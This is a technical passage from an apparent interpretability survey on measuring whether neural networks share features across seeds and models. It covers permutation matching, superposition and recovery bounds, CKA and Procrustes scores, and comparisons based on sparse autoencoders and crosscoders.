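The correlations are exactly 0 only because the features are equally frequent. If feature 5 were active on half of the inputs and the others on an eighth each, the first neurons would correlate at 0.43 and the second neurons still at 0, for an average of 0.21. The increase comes from feature 5, the only feature that both networks store in the same place, so it gives no information about the other four.

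### Pairing the dictionaries

A dictionary can separate the five features in either network. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest entries of its code and sets the rest to zero. It can do this here with five latents, whose directions are the corners of the pentagon, and one entry kept. When feature 1 is active in A, the activation's dot product with feature 1's direction is 1, while its dot products with the other directions are 0.31 or −0.81. The SAE therefore keeps the right latent at the right strength. The same works for B.

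It remains to decide which latent in A corresponds to which in B. One way is to compare their decoder directions, and the other is to compare the inputs on which they are active:

| Feature of A's latent | B's latent with the same direction | B's latent active on the same inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every pair matched by direction has a cosine of 1, but four of the five pairs are wrong. The two latents in a wrong pair are never active together, so their activations have a correlation of −0.25. Matching by activity gets all five pairs right, each with a correlation of 1.

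Explained variance and McCann's comparison of decoders would both show a perfect match between these two networks. B produces the same five activation vectors as A, so A's SAE reconstructs them all without error and without rotation, although it uses the wrong latent on four of the five inputs. Only comparing each latent's activity across the two networks would reveal the problem.

### The product of the two mixing matrices

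Longon and colleagues give a general account of how the arrangement of features affects permutation matching. Let W_A be the matrix whose columns are A's feature directions. Each row then lists one neuron's weights on all the features. W_B is the same for B, with the features in the same order. Assume that the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, and scale every row to length 1. The correlations between the neurons of the two networks are then the entries of

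C = W_A W_Bᵀ

Each entry multiplies the two neurons' weights on every feature and adds up the results. With N neurons in each network, the permutation score is

score = (1/N) × max over permutations π of [ C₁,π(1) + … + C_N,π(N) ]

This formula assumes that the networks share all their features, so it can't measure whether they do. The score reaches 1 only if every neuron in A has a partner with identical weights. Longon and colleagues also allow for flipped signs, but that would require absolute correlations, since a neuron and its negative correlate at −1.

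The pentagon fits the formula even though its features exclude one another and are therefore slightly correlated. The five directions add up to zero, which cancels the effect of those correlations on C.

The formula also gives the earlier 1/√n rule, because the dot product of a row with a single 1 and a row with n entries of 1/√n is at most 1/√n.

A fall of this size can also occur without superposition. The feature directions may still be perpendicular, as with the tilted cat and car, in which case a rotation restores the score to 1.

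Longon and colleagues derive the theory only for permutations. It extends to rotations because C is also the matrix in the Procrustes solution. The best rotation's score is the sum of C's singular values divided by N. This score reaches 1 only if every feature has the same length in both networks and every pair of features has the same dot product in both. These conditions hold when all the features are perpendicular and equally long, so a rotation is then enough. In superposition, some features have to overlap, and networks trained from different seeds may have different overlapping features.

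The effect also occurs in larger networks. Suppose two networks each store the same 1,000 features in 100 neurons, along independent random directions. The best permutation would score roughly 0.07 and the best rotation roughly 0.27.

### When a dictionary can recover the features

Recovery is possible only if two different sets of active features never produce the same activations. In the pentagon this holds for one active feature but not for two. If features 1 and 4 are both active in A, the activations are

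(0.31, 0.95) + (0.31, −0.95) = (0.62, 0)

which is also what feature 5 produces at strength 0.62. No method could tell from the activations which of the two had happened.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, makes this condition precise with the *restricted isometry constant* δ_s. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖z‖²

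holds for every code z with at most s active features. A small constant means that W nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. Foucart, in *A Note on Guaranteed Sparse Recovery via ℓ1-Minimization*, cites the basic result: some algorithm can recover every code with s active features if and only if δ₂ₛ is below 1. The 2s appears because the difference between two codes with s active features can have 2s non-zero entries, and W must not send that difference to zero. The pentagon has δ₂ = 0.81, so one active feature is recoverable. Any four directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so δ₄ is at least 1, and two active features are not.

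That result does not give a way to find the code. The usual practical method is ℓ1-minimisation, which picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that reproduce the activations. *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (Candès, 2008) gave the bound that Longon and colleagues use, which according to Foucart guarantees recovery when δ₂ₛ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (2013) raises the limit to about 0.71, and Foucart notes that it can't go higher. The pentagon's δ₂ₛ exceeds both limits and recovery is still possible, so these bounds are sufficient but not necessary.

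Longon and colleagues conclude that if both networks meet the condition and an exact method recovers the features, matching the recovered features gives a score of 1. This conclusion holds if the bound is stated for codes with 2K active features, but they state it for K, which is too weak. With K = 1, every set of unit-length directions has δ₁ = 0, even if two features share a direction. With K = 2, *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants*, by Cai, Wang and Xu, constructs a case with δ₂ = 1/3 in which recovery is impossible.

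In the paper's shifted-pairs example, features 1 and 2 share a neuron in A, and features 2 and 3 share one in B. Features 1 and 2 therefore lie along the same direction in A, so δ₂ = 1. An activation of 1 on their neuron could come from either feature, so no dictionary can distinguish them. The best dictionary for A has one latent for "1 or 2", and the best for B has one for "2 or 3". These two latents correlate at 0.5, as the neurons did.

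The low score in that example reflects a difference in what information the networks' activations contain, as well as in how the networks arrange their features. A can distinguish 2 from 3 but not from 1, while B can distinguish it from 1 but not from 3. Liu and colleagues argue that such a difference should count as genuine misalignment, and I think they are right, since later layers can't use a distinction that the activations don't contain.

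A small change to the example avoids the problem. Let four neurons store six features, each spread equally over a different pair of neurons:

| Feature | Neurons in A | Neurons in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

The two networks differ only in that features 1 and 2 are swapped. All six directions are distinct, so a dictionary can separate the features as long as they are rarely active together. For uncorrelated features, the best permutation scores 0.83, because two of the four neurons share only two of their three features with their partners. The best rotation also scores 0.83. All the weights are positive, so a ReLU would leave this arrangement unchanged. In the pentagon, it would turn feature 3 in network A into (0, 0).

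### How many neurons recovery takes

If the feature directions are random, there is a rule of thumb for the number of neurons. With n features, of which k are active at a time, recovery needs a width of the order of

k ln(n/k)

though the exact constant is not known in general. Liu and colleagues tested this with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active on each input. The formula gives about 111 and 177 neurons. They trained pairs of linear compressions from different seeds, each together with a TopK decoder that learned to return the true features. Above the threshold, a linear map from one network's recovered features predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, while a map between the raw activations did worse the more the networks compressed. Below the threshold, the recovered features lost their advantage too.

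In that test the decoder learned from the true features, which are unknown in a real network. An ordinary SAE must discover the directions from the activations alone. Liu and colleagues also trained ordinary SAEs, which restored most, but not quite all, of the agreement above the threshold. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, so the result is probably optimistic for networks where both are unknown.

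### Toy networks with 64 features

The toy networks that Longon and colleagues trained from pairs of seeds had to reproduce 64 features through a layer of 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Each feature was active 10% of the time, at a random strength between 0 and 1, and the most important feature counted about nine times as much in the loss as the least important. The networks computed

ẑ = W ReLU(Wᵀz) + b

with the ReLU on the hidden neurons. The theory assumes a purely linear mixture, so it applies only approximately here.

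The networks trained from different seeds arranged their shared features differently. Longon and colleagues then trained a separate TopK SAE with 64 latents on each network and compared the soft-matching score of the latents with that of the neurons. They computed the scores on data that the SAEs had not seen, after removing latents that were never active.

With 16 and 32 neurons, the latents matched much better than the neurons did. With 32, the latents' score approached 1, as it should when both networks represent nearly all 64 features. The paper attributes the remaining gap to SAE errors and possibly to more basic limits on what SAEs can separate. With eight neurons, the latents matched worse than the neurons did.

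They suspect that the two eight-neuron networks shared too few features, which could lower the score even if the dictionaries were perfect. If each network represented 12 features and the two had only six in common, six latents in each dictionary would have no true match, and the score would be about 0.5.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow models gave some features a substantial direction and shrank the rest to almost nothing, even when all the features were equally frequent. The width at which every feature gets a direction grows in proportion to E ln(n/E), the same expression as for recovery, where E is the average number of active features. Equally frequent features are interchangeable in this setting, so only randomness in training can determine which ones a model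 drops, and two seeds would presumably drop different ones.

For the networks of Longon and colleagues, E is 6.4 and the expression gives 14.7. Eight neurons is well below that, 16 is slightly above it and 32 is far above it, which matches the pattern in the scores. The agreement is only suggestive, because the formula leaves out a constant factor and Guo and colleagues put the ReLU on the output instead of the hidden neurons. They also found that uneven frequencies raise the required width, and that rare features are lost first. Real features vary greatly in frequency, so networks may need to be wider than the formula implies before separate runs represent the same features.

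The SAEs may also cause the low score at eight neurons by failing to separate features that the networks share. Because the true features are known in a toy model, one could recompute the score using only latents for features that both networks represent. If the score then rose above the neurons' score, features missing from one of the networks would explain the fall. Longon and colleagues identify shared features by requiring that the lengths of a feature's two directions multiply to at least 1. This rule is strict, since a feature with length 0.95 in both networks fails it, so one should also try lower thresholds.

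An SAE has more units than the network, and they are active more sparsely, which might change a matching score by itself. To control for this, Longon and colleagues replaced one of the two trained SAEs with a randomly initialised one that had the same number of latents and the same limit on how many could be active, but had learned nothing about the features. This control doesn't account for everything that training adds, so they also compared latents directly with the true features. At all three sizes, the latents correlated with the features better than the neurons did, and the advantage grew with the number of neurons.

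Longon and colleagues also tried linear regression, for which only the first network needs a dictionary. In the pentagon example, A's two neurons predict nothing about B's, but A's five latents predict them exactly, because each of B's neurons is a weighted sum of the five features. In both the toy networks and the image networks, one seed's latents generally predicted the other seed's neurons better than the first seed's neurons did. Except in the toy networks with 32 neurons, predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. Longon and colleagues attribute the worse results to the errors of the two SAEs adding up. Errors in the dictionaries can therefore cause a low score between them, even when the networks share their features.

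## What high or low CKA and Procrustes scores say about shared features

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best matches one layer's activations to another's, and any distance that remains measures how different the two layers are. Linear CKA measures their similarity without computing a rotation. Both methods give one number for each pair of layers and don't require pairing neurons or listing features.

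### The two formulas

Let X be a table of network A's activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let Y be the same for network B on the same inputs. Subtract the mean from every column. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing networks with

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Up to a constant, XᵀY contains the covariance of every neuron in A with every neuron in B, and the numerator adds up their squares. Comparing inputs instead of neurons gives the same number. XXᵀ lists the dot products between A's activation vectors for all pairs of inputs, and CKA is the cosine similarity between this list and B's.

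For the Procrustes distance, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first divide each table by its norm. The squared distance that remains after the best rotation is then

d(X, Y) = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. It is 0 if a rotation turns one table into the other and 2 if no neuron in A correlates with any neuron in B.

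Rotating either network's activations leaves the singular values of XᵀY unchanged, so it changes neither the CKA nor the Procrustes score. Shifting all activations by a constant or changing their overall scale also leaves both scores unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes them. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a useful score must change under such stretching. They prove that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map can't distinguish one set of activations from another.

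CKA and Procrustes scores both ignore rotation, so neither can support claim (a), that the networks have the same neurons up to order. Comparing the tilted cat and car directions with the untilted ones gives a CKA of 1 and a Procrustes distance of 0, as does comparing a transformer's residual stream with a randomly rotated copy. Ignoring overall scale, a score is perfect exactly when claim (b) holds for the inputs tested, meaning that the networks have the same geometry up to rotation. Scores between the extremes are harder to interpret.

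### How one strong direction can produce a high score

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite CKA in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of A's component i, and let uᵢ list its values over the inputs, scaled to length 1. With μⱼ and vⱼ for B,

CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

where the sum in the numerator runs over all pairs of components. If a component has ten times the variance of another in both networks, agreement on it counts a hundred times as much.

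Suppose each network represents 11 uncorrelated features along perpendicular directions. One feature has a variance of 10 and the other ten have a variance of 1. The networks share the strong feature, but their weak features are all different. Then

CKA = 10² / (10² + 10 × 1²) = 0.91

although the networks share only one feature in 11. The Procrustes distance is 1, halfway between identical and unrelated, because the shared feature carries half of the variance. Procrustes weights directions by their variance and not by its square, so it is the stricter score here. Weak features still count for little, though. If two networks differ only in a feature that carries 0.1% of the variance, the distance is 0.002.

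Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different seeds were similar mainly along the components with the largest variance, which spanned far fewer dimensions than the layers had. In the 64-neuron layer before the output, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions. Any network that separates CIFAR-10's ten classes well needs about that many directions there, so two networks could share all ten directions and still recognise the classes by different features.

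### Tests against what the networks can do

Ding and colleagues measured how much of a layer one can delete before each score registers the change. They took the last layer of a BERT language model, removed its principal components starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original layer. They also trained a linear probe to detect sentiment from what was left. For a baseline, they used the distance between models from different seeds:

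| Measure | Components deleted before the distance exceeds the baseline | Probe accuracy at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

A BERT layer reduced to about 23 of its 768 components has as high a CKA score with the original layer as the same layer from another seed does. A probe on the full layer was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, but on the reduced layer it lost more than half of that advantage. A CKA score as high as the one between two BERT seeds could therefore hide large differences in what each layer represents.

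PWCCA was the most sensitive measure in this test but did badly in another, where it gave the seventh layers of two networks trained from different seeds a lower similarity than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Kornblith and colleagues also used each measure to match a layer of one image classifier to the corresponding layer in networks trained from other seeds. CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the versions of CCA. This supports using CKA to match layers. But the test only requires the corresponding layer to score higher than the other layers, which is possible even if the two layers share few weak features.

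Networks that perform equally well on ordinary data can behave differently on unusual inputs, so Ding and colleagues also checked whether the scores predict such differences. They used 100 BERT models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. The models' accuracy on sentence pairs designed to defeat a word-overlap shortcut ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The rank correlation between distance and difference in accuracy was 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. When the pre-training seeds also differed, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.24 on two other tests. For image classifiers trained from separate seeds and tested on corrupted photographs, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.04.

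Ding and colleagues suggest that these correlations may be low partly because the accuracies varied less. The formulas are another reason to expect low correlations, because a feature that matters only for unusual inputs has little variance on ordinary ones and so contributes almost nothing to either score.

### Outliers and deliberate manipulation

A single input can also determine a CKA score. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compares a layer with a copy of itself in which some activation vectors have moved, and calculates the limit of CKA as they move further away. The limit depends on the layer's *participation ratio*, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which measures how many directions carry most of the activity. With 10,000 inputs and a participation ratio of 100, moving one typical vector far enough reduces CKA to about 0.001, even though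 the other 9,999 are unchanged.

In the image classifier, the vector had to move very far. Transformers, however, naturally produce extreme vectors at the first token, as described earlier. If two language models both have these outliers, the effect is the opposite. The difference between first tokens and all others dominates both tables of dot products, so CKA is close to 1 regardless of how the models represent the remaining tokens. Anyone comparing language models with CKA should therefore also compute it without the first token.

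Davari and colleagues also retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier to keep its outputs but change the CKA between its own layers. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when they made all the layers look similar, and 85.4% when they made them all look dissimilar. In the network whose layers looked similar, part of one class had moved away from the rest. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree. Ordinary training has no such objective, and these experiments compared layers within one network, not networks trained from different seeds. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they study may not arise in many applications.

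Their comparison with an untrained network is more relevant to claims about learned features. The untrained network's early layers had a fairly high CKA with those of a trained classifier, although the filters looked completely different. Kornblith and colleagues found, in other networks, that trained classifiers were much more similar to each other than to untrained ones. CKA therefore needs the same untrained baseline as matched correlations.

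### The case for weighting strong directions

Defenders of CKA can reply that strong directions deserve more weight. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the largest components are consistent across seeds and that, at least in linear models, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Distances between activation vectors, which depend mainly on the large components, are also useful in practical tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another.

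Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) make the defence precise in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Suppose we want to read a quantity z, with one value for each input, from a layer with activations X. We choose weights w to make the linear readout Xw agree with z, with a penalty on large weights. The best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so the readout is proportional to XXᵀz. Linear CKA is exactly the dot product of the two networks' best readouts, averaged over random choices of z and then normalised. A high CKA therefore means the two layers give similar readouts on average.

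The average is over targets that give each input an independent random value, and few useful features look like that. In the example with 11 features, the average agreement is 0.91 even though B lacks ten of A's features, all of them weak. If the target is one of those ten, A's readout follows it and B's readout is 0. Harvey and colleagues also derive scores for the targets on which the readouts agree most and least, and suggest comparing networks on chosen sets of targets. To study shared features, one could report the agreement on each of a few hundred labelled properties of the inputs.

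A small Procrustes distance provably implies a small average difference between readouts. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two tables of dot products is confined to a few dimensions. If many weak features differ, the readouts can be close on average while the Procrustes distance is large.

The defence works for claims about strong, easily readable directions but not for claims about all the features in a layer, because the probe in Ding and colleagues' deletion test still used directions that hardly affected CKA.

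### Low scores between networks with the same features

The two pentagons in the previous section represent the same five features and have a CKA of 0. Comparing information instead of geometry can avoid such results. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks. The pentagons meet this condition. But Kornblith and colleagues had already objected that every layer of an invertible network contains all the information in the input. By this standard, the first and last layers of such a network would count as similar, however differently they arrange that information.

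Liu and colleagues keep the usual scores and calculate what superposition does to them. Suppose both networks represent the same n features in m neurons, with feature directions as the columns of W_A and W_B. The Gram matrix G_A = W_AᵀW_A lists the dot products between all pairs of A's feature directions, and G_B does the same for B. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, then for a large number of inputs

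CKA ≈ tr(G_A G_B) / √(tr(G_A²) · tr(G_B²))

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' Gram matrices. The features do not appear in this formula, so the score depends only on how each network arranges them.

For independent random arrangements, the value is easy to estimate. Take n = 1,000 features of length 1 in m = 100 neurons. The 1,000 diagonal entries of each Gram matrix are the squared lengths, all equal to 1, and they agree between the networks. The roughly one million off-diagonal entries measure the overlap between different features. Their squares average 1/m, or 0.01, so they add up to about 10,000 in each matrix, but they are unrelated between the networks and their products cancel. The score is therefore about

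1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000) = 0.09

In general, CKA is m/(m + n) for m neurons and n features, or roughly m/n when there are many more features than neurons. The Procrustes distance for the same case is about 1.46, since the best rotation scores 0.27, as calculated in the previous section. Either number could easily be mistaken for evidence that the networks have little in common.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with 1,000 features, of which 2 to 64 were active at a time. Its predictions closely matched the measured scores, averaged over 200 random pairs of arrangements at each width. They describe independent arrangements as the worst case. Training might lead two seeds to similar arrangements, which would raise their score.

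### When sharing fewer features raises the score

Because compression lowers the score, CKA can score a pair of networks higher than another pair that shares more features. If each network has 1,000 features but the two share only a fraction u of them, the expected score is multiplied by u. Two networks with 300 neurons each that share 700 features score about 0.7 × 300/1,300 = 0.16, while two networks with 100 neurons each that share all 1,000 features score 0.09.

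Liu and colleagues found this *rank inversion* in simulations where the overlap ranged from 70% to 100%. They kept one network at three times the rule-of-thumb width for recovering the features and varied the other between one and three times that width. Some partially overlapping pairs scored higher than a fully overlapping pair whose second network was narrower. Every network was wide enough by that rule for its features to be recovered, so lost information doesn't explain the fully overlapping pair's low score.

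All these predictions assume that features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real features occur together and differ greatly in strength. Liu and colleagues expect their qualitative conclusions to hold for real features, but unequal strengths can reverse the effect on the score. In the earlier example of 1,000 features in 100 neurons, CKA rises from 0.09 to about 0.97 if one shared feature has as much variance as the other 999 combined. It is also about 0.97 if the networks share *only* that feature. A dominant direction can therefore hide both the effect of superposition and a nearly complete lack of shared features. Some language models have directions that dominate much more, as the Qwen example in the introduction showed.

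### The platonic representation hypothesis

The platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh, Cheung and colleagues in 2024, holds that models trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of the world. This goes well beyond the claim that networks of one architecture trained from two seeds learn the same features. The hypothesis is based partly on the observation that similarity scores rise with model size.

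Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation for that trend. Larger models have more neurons per feature and so compress their features less, which raises the score even if smaller models share just as many features. If so, smaller models might already have converged on the same features, and only the arrangement of those features changes with size.

Using too few inputs can also make CKA rise with model size. For two unrelated sets of random activations with participation ratio D, measured on N inputs, CKA is about D/(N + D) rather than 0. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for D = 100 and 0.5 for D = 1,000. If larger models spread their activity over more directions, their scores will rise on a fixed set of inputs even if they share no features. With 10,000 inputs, the chance values fall to 0.01 and 0.09. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024)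 found that most versions of CKA had stabilised by 10,000 images. Shuffling one model's inputs, the control suggested earlier for matched neurons, would measure the chance value.

Liu and colleagues report that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) questioned whether the trend is robust for global scores such as CKA, but found that local neighbourhoods agree better between models. A local score tests whether the inputs closest to a given input in one model are also closest to it in the other. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for one such score, CKNNA, which it credits to Huh and colleagues. CKNNA is CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both models.

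Superposition would produce this difference between global and local scores. Suppose each input activates 10 of 1,000 features at strength 1, and each network stores the features as random directions in 100 neurons. The squared distance between two inputs is about 20, give or take 2.8, if they share no features, and about 2, give or take 0.3, if they share nine. Close pairs therefore stay close in both networks. But nearly all pairs share few or no features, and which of these are slightly closer together depends on how each network arranges its features. These pairs make up most of a global score. Liu and colleagues make the general point but leave a formal analysis of local scores to future work. With stronger compression, neighbourhoods can change too, as in the two pentagons, where no feature has the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

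Agreement between neighbourhoods is only indirect evidence of shared features. Two photographs of the same dog, taken a second apart, will be neighbours in almost any network, whether it recognises dogs by their ears or by their fur. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that the most local version of CKA it tested varied more with the particular images than linear CKA did, and needed 30,000 images to become stable.

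## Matching features with learned dictionaries

Unlike scores for whole layers, dictionaries can in principle show which features two networks share, because they turn each layer into a list of latents that one can compare individually. Researchers either train a separate dictionary on each network and pair the latents afterwards, or train a single dictionary on both networks at once.

### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

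With separate dictionaries, the procedure is:

1. Train an SAE on one layer of network A and another SAE on the corresponding layer of network B.
2. Run both networks on the same inputs and record how active each latent is on every input.
3. Correlate every latent of A with every latent of B.
4. Give each latent in A its most correlated partner, or find the best one-to-one assignment.
5. Average the correlations of the pairs, or count those above a threshold, on inputs that played no part in the pairing.

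The pairing relies on activity because the decoder directions of different networks are in different coordinates. Even after a rotation, the nearest direction in the other network can belong to a different feature, as in the two pentagons.

Each SAE is trained only on its own network's activations, so nothing in the procedure pushes the latents to agree. A close match is therefore good evidence that both networks contain similar information. A missing match is harder to interpret, because network B may lack the feature or B's SAE may have failed to find it. If both networks represent a feature and each SAE independently has a 60% chance of finding it, both SAEs will find it only 36% of the time.

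### Training one dictionary for both networks

In a joint dictionary, the latents of the two networks are paired from the start. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, each network has its own encoder E and decoder D, but the codes have the same numbering. Training minimises

Σ ‖yᵢ − Dᵢ TopK(Eⱼ yⱼ)‖²

where y is a network's activation vector, and i and j each stand for network a or b. The sum has four terms. In two of them, a network's code has to reconstruct its own activations, as in an ordinary SAE. In the other two, the code has to reconstruct the *other* network's activations. These cross terms make the numbering agree.

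They also favour shared features. Suppose all features are perpendicular and each adds variance v to the activations of any network that has it. A latent for a shared feature can remove v from all four errors. A latent for a feature that only network a has can reduce only one error, so that feature would need a variance of 4v to reduce the total error as much. If latents are scarce, the dictionary will contain mostly shared features, and counting its latents would overstate how much the networks have in common.

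Universal SAEs are also joint dictionaries. According to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Thasarathan and colleagues trained one across several vision models. Crosscoders compute a single code from both networks' activations and decode it separately for each network. If only A has a feature, the feature's latent can have a decoder vector close to zero for B, so a crosscoder can represent features that only one network has as well as shared ones. But each latent has a single activation per input for both networks, so we can't check whether the feature is active on the same inputs in both.

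Correlated features can mislead both procedures. Suppose network A recognises cats by their whiskers and network B by their ears, and the two features correlate at 0.9 in the test photographs. Separate dictionaries would pair A's whisker latent with B's ear latent, and a joint dictionary might use one latent for both features. Photographs with the ears hidden would reveal the difference.

### Latents shared between language models

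In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used separate dictionaries to compare language models that split text into the same tokens. The models differed in size or version, so this was a harder test than comparing two models that differ only in their random seed.

They paired each latent with its most correlated partner. They then removed latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose latents shared no keyword among their five most activating tokens, and cases in which several latents had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

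For these pairs, they used two scores to test whether the decoder directions were arranged similarly in both models. SVCCA keeps the main components of each set of directions and finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the sets. RSA lists the distances between every two directions within each model and correlates the two lists. As a control, they shuffled the pairing.

SVCCA was 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA was only 0.195, but it fell to 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Some groups of latents with related meanings also scored well. For 24 latents about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. For latents about countries in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant.

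The high SVCCA scores are evidence against the worst case for superposition, in which each network gives its features independent random directions. In that case, the directions of the paired latents would have no linear relation across many features. The low RSA scores suggest that the distances between features still differ considerably from one network to the other. SVCCA can miss these differences because it allows some directions to stretch more than others.

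The 20% of pairs that survived doesn't measure how many features the models share, because some of the removed latents may have been genuine matches, such as two detectors for full stops. Some of the surviving pairs may also have matched by accident, because the correlations for the Pythia models used only 30,000 tokens. The Pythia-70m SAE has 32,768 latents, of which 16 are active on each token, so an average latent was active on about 15 of those tokens. If a latent is active on just one token, it correlates perfectly with any latent in the other model that is active only there. Such a pair also passes the keyword test, unless the token is punctuation or padding.

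As another control, Lan and colleagues randomised all the weights of Pythia-70m except its embeddings and trained SAEs on the result. When they compared these with SAEs from the trained model, the scores were very low and only 1% of pairs remained. But these SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the public SAEs in the main Pythia comparison. With such short training, only 2% to 4% of pairs remained even in comparisons without randomised weights. It would also help to compare two differently randomised networks. Both would pass on information about the current token, so their latents might match even though neither network had learned anything.

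### Image classifiers from different seeds

Longon and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of networks that differed only in seed. They trained two copies of ResNet50 and two of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, then trained a TopK SAE on an intermediate layer and a deep layer of each. They computed the soft-matching score on 50,000 validation images, separately for the neurons and the SAE latents.

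In the vision transformer, the latents matched better than the neurons at both depths, more so in the deep layer. In ResNet50, the latents matched better in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate one. Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers have sparser and more complex features, which are more likely to be in superposition. If the intermediate features of ResNet50 are already mostly separate, an SAE adds errors there without much benefit.

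Linear regression between the seeds improved only when the first network's latents replaced its neurons as predictors of the second network's neurons. Superposition would explain this improvement.

Another explanation for the improvement is that SAE latents are simply better regression inputs, since they are non-linear functions of the neurons and there are more of them. A comparison with randomly initialised SAEs partly addresses this concern, but Longon and colleagues acknowledge that a trained SAE might still construct useful new combinations instead of recovering the network's own features. They also found that latents from standard pre-trained classifiers predicted one person's brain responses better than the neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for ViT-B/16. The networks and the brain may share features, but better regression inputs would also explain this result.

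### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues applied their joint dictionaries to two vision models: DINO, which learns from images alone, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For each pair of layers, they trained a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons and 64 active latents per image. They then used linear regression to predict one layer's activations, first from the other layer's neurons and then from its latents. On 10,000 held-out images, the latents gave better predictions than the neurons for most pairs.

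But training had already optimised for this result. One of the cross terms is the error of D_b TopK(E_a y_a), which is a linear prediction of b's activations from a's latents, and the test measures how well a linear map can make the same prediction. Using held-out images rules out simple memorisation, but the latents still have the advantage of being trained for this task, which the neurons were not.

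The result shows that a non-linear function of one layer predicts the other better than a linear function does. This would be true if the layers held the same features in different superposition arrangements, as in the pentagons, or if one layer computed new features from those in the other. A useful control would be to train a network with the same cross terms but without the sparsity limit. If that network predicted equally well, the improvement would not be specific to sparse features.

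Some of the comparisons may be within a single network. Liu and colleagues tested 630 pairs of layers, using two activation sites per layer in CLIP and one in DINO. If both models have 12 layers, there are 36 sites, which form exactly 630 pairs. Only 288 of these would compare DINO with CLIP. The rest would compare different sites within the same model, which would probably share many features anyway. Separate results for the two kinds of pairs would be more informative about convergence.

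### How much two dictionaries of one network differ

The main objection to all these comparisons is that dictionaries differ even when they come from the same network. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the SAE's seed. Only 42% of latents were shared, meaning that their encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

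With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE were still missing from all of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents must therefore reappear much more reliably than others. Both figures fit a rough model in which about 38% of latents reappear every time and the rest reappear about 7% of the time.

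Some of the unreliable latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its automated explanation predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A dictionary can therefore leave out something interpretable that the network represents.

Agreement depends strongly on the size of the dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary with only 15 latents and found that most of them reappeared. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared seeds at three larger sizes:

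| Source | Latents | Matched across SAE seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
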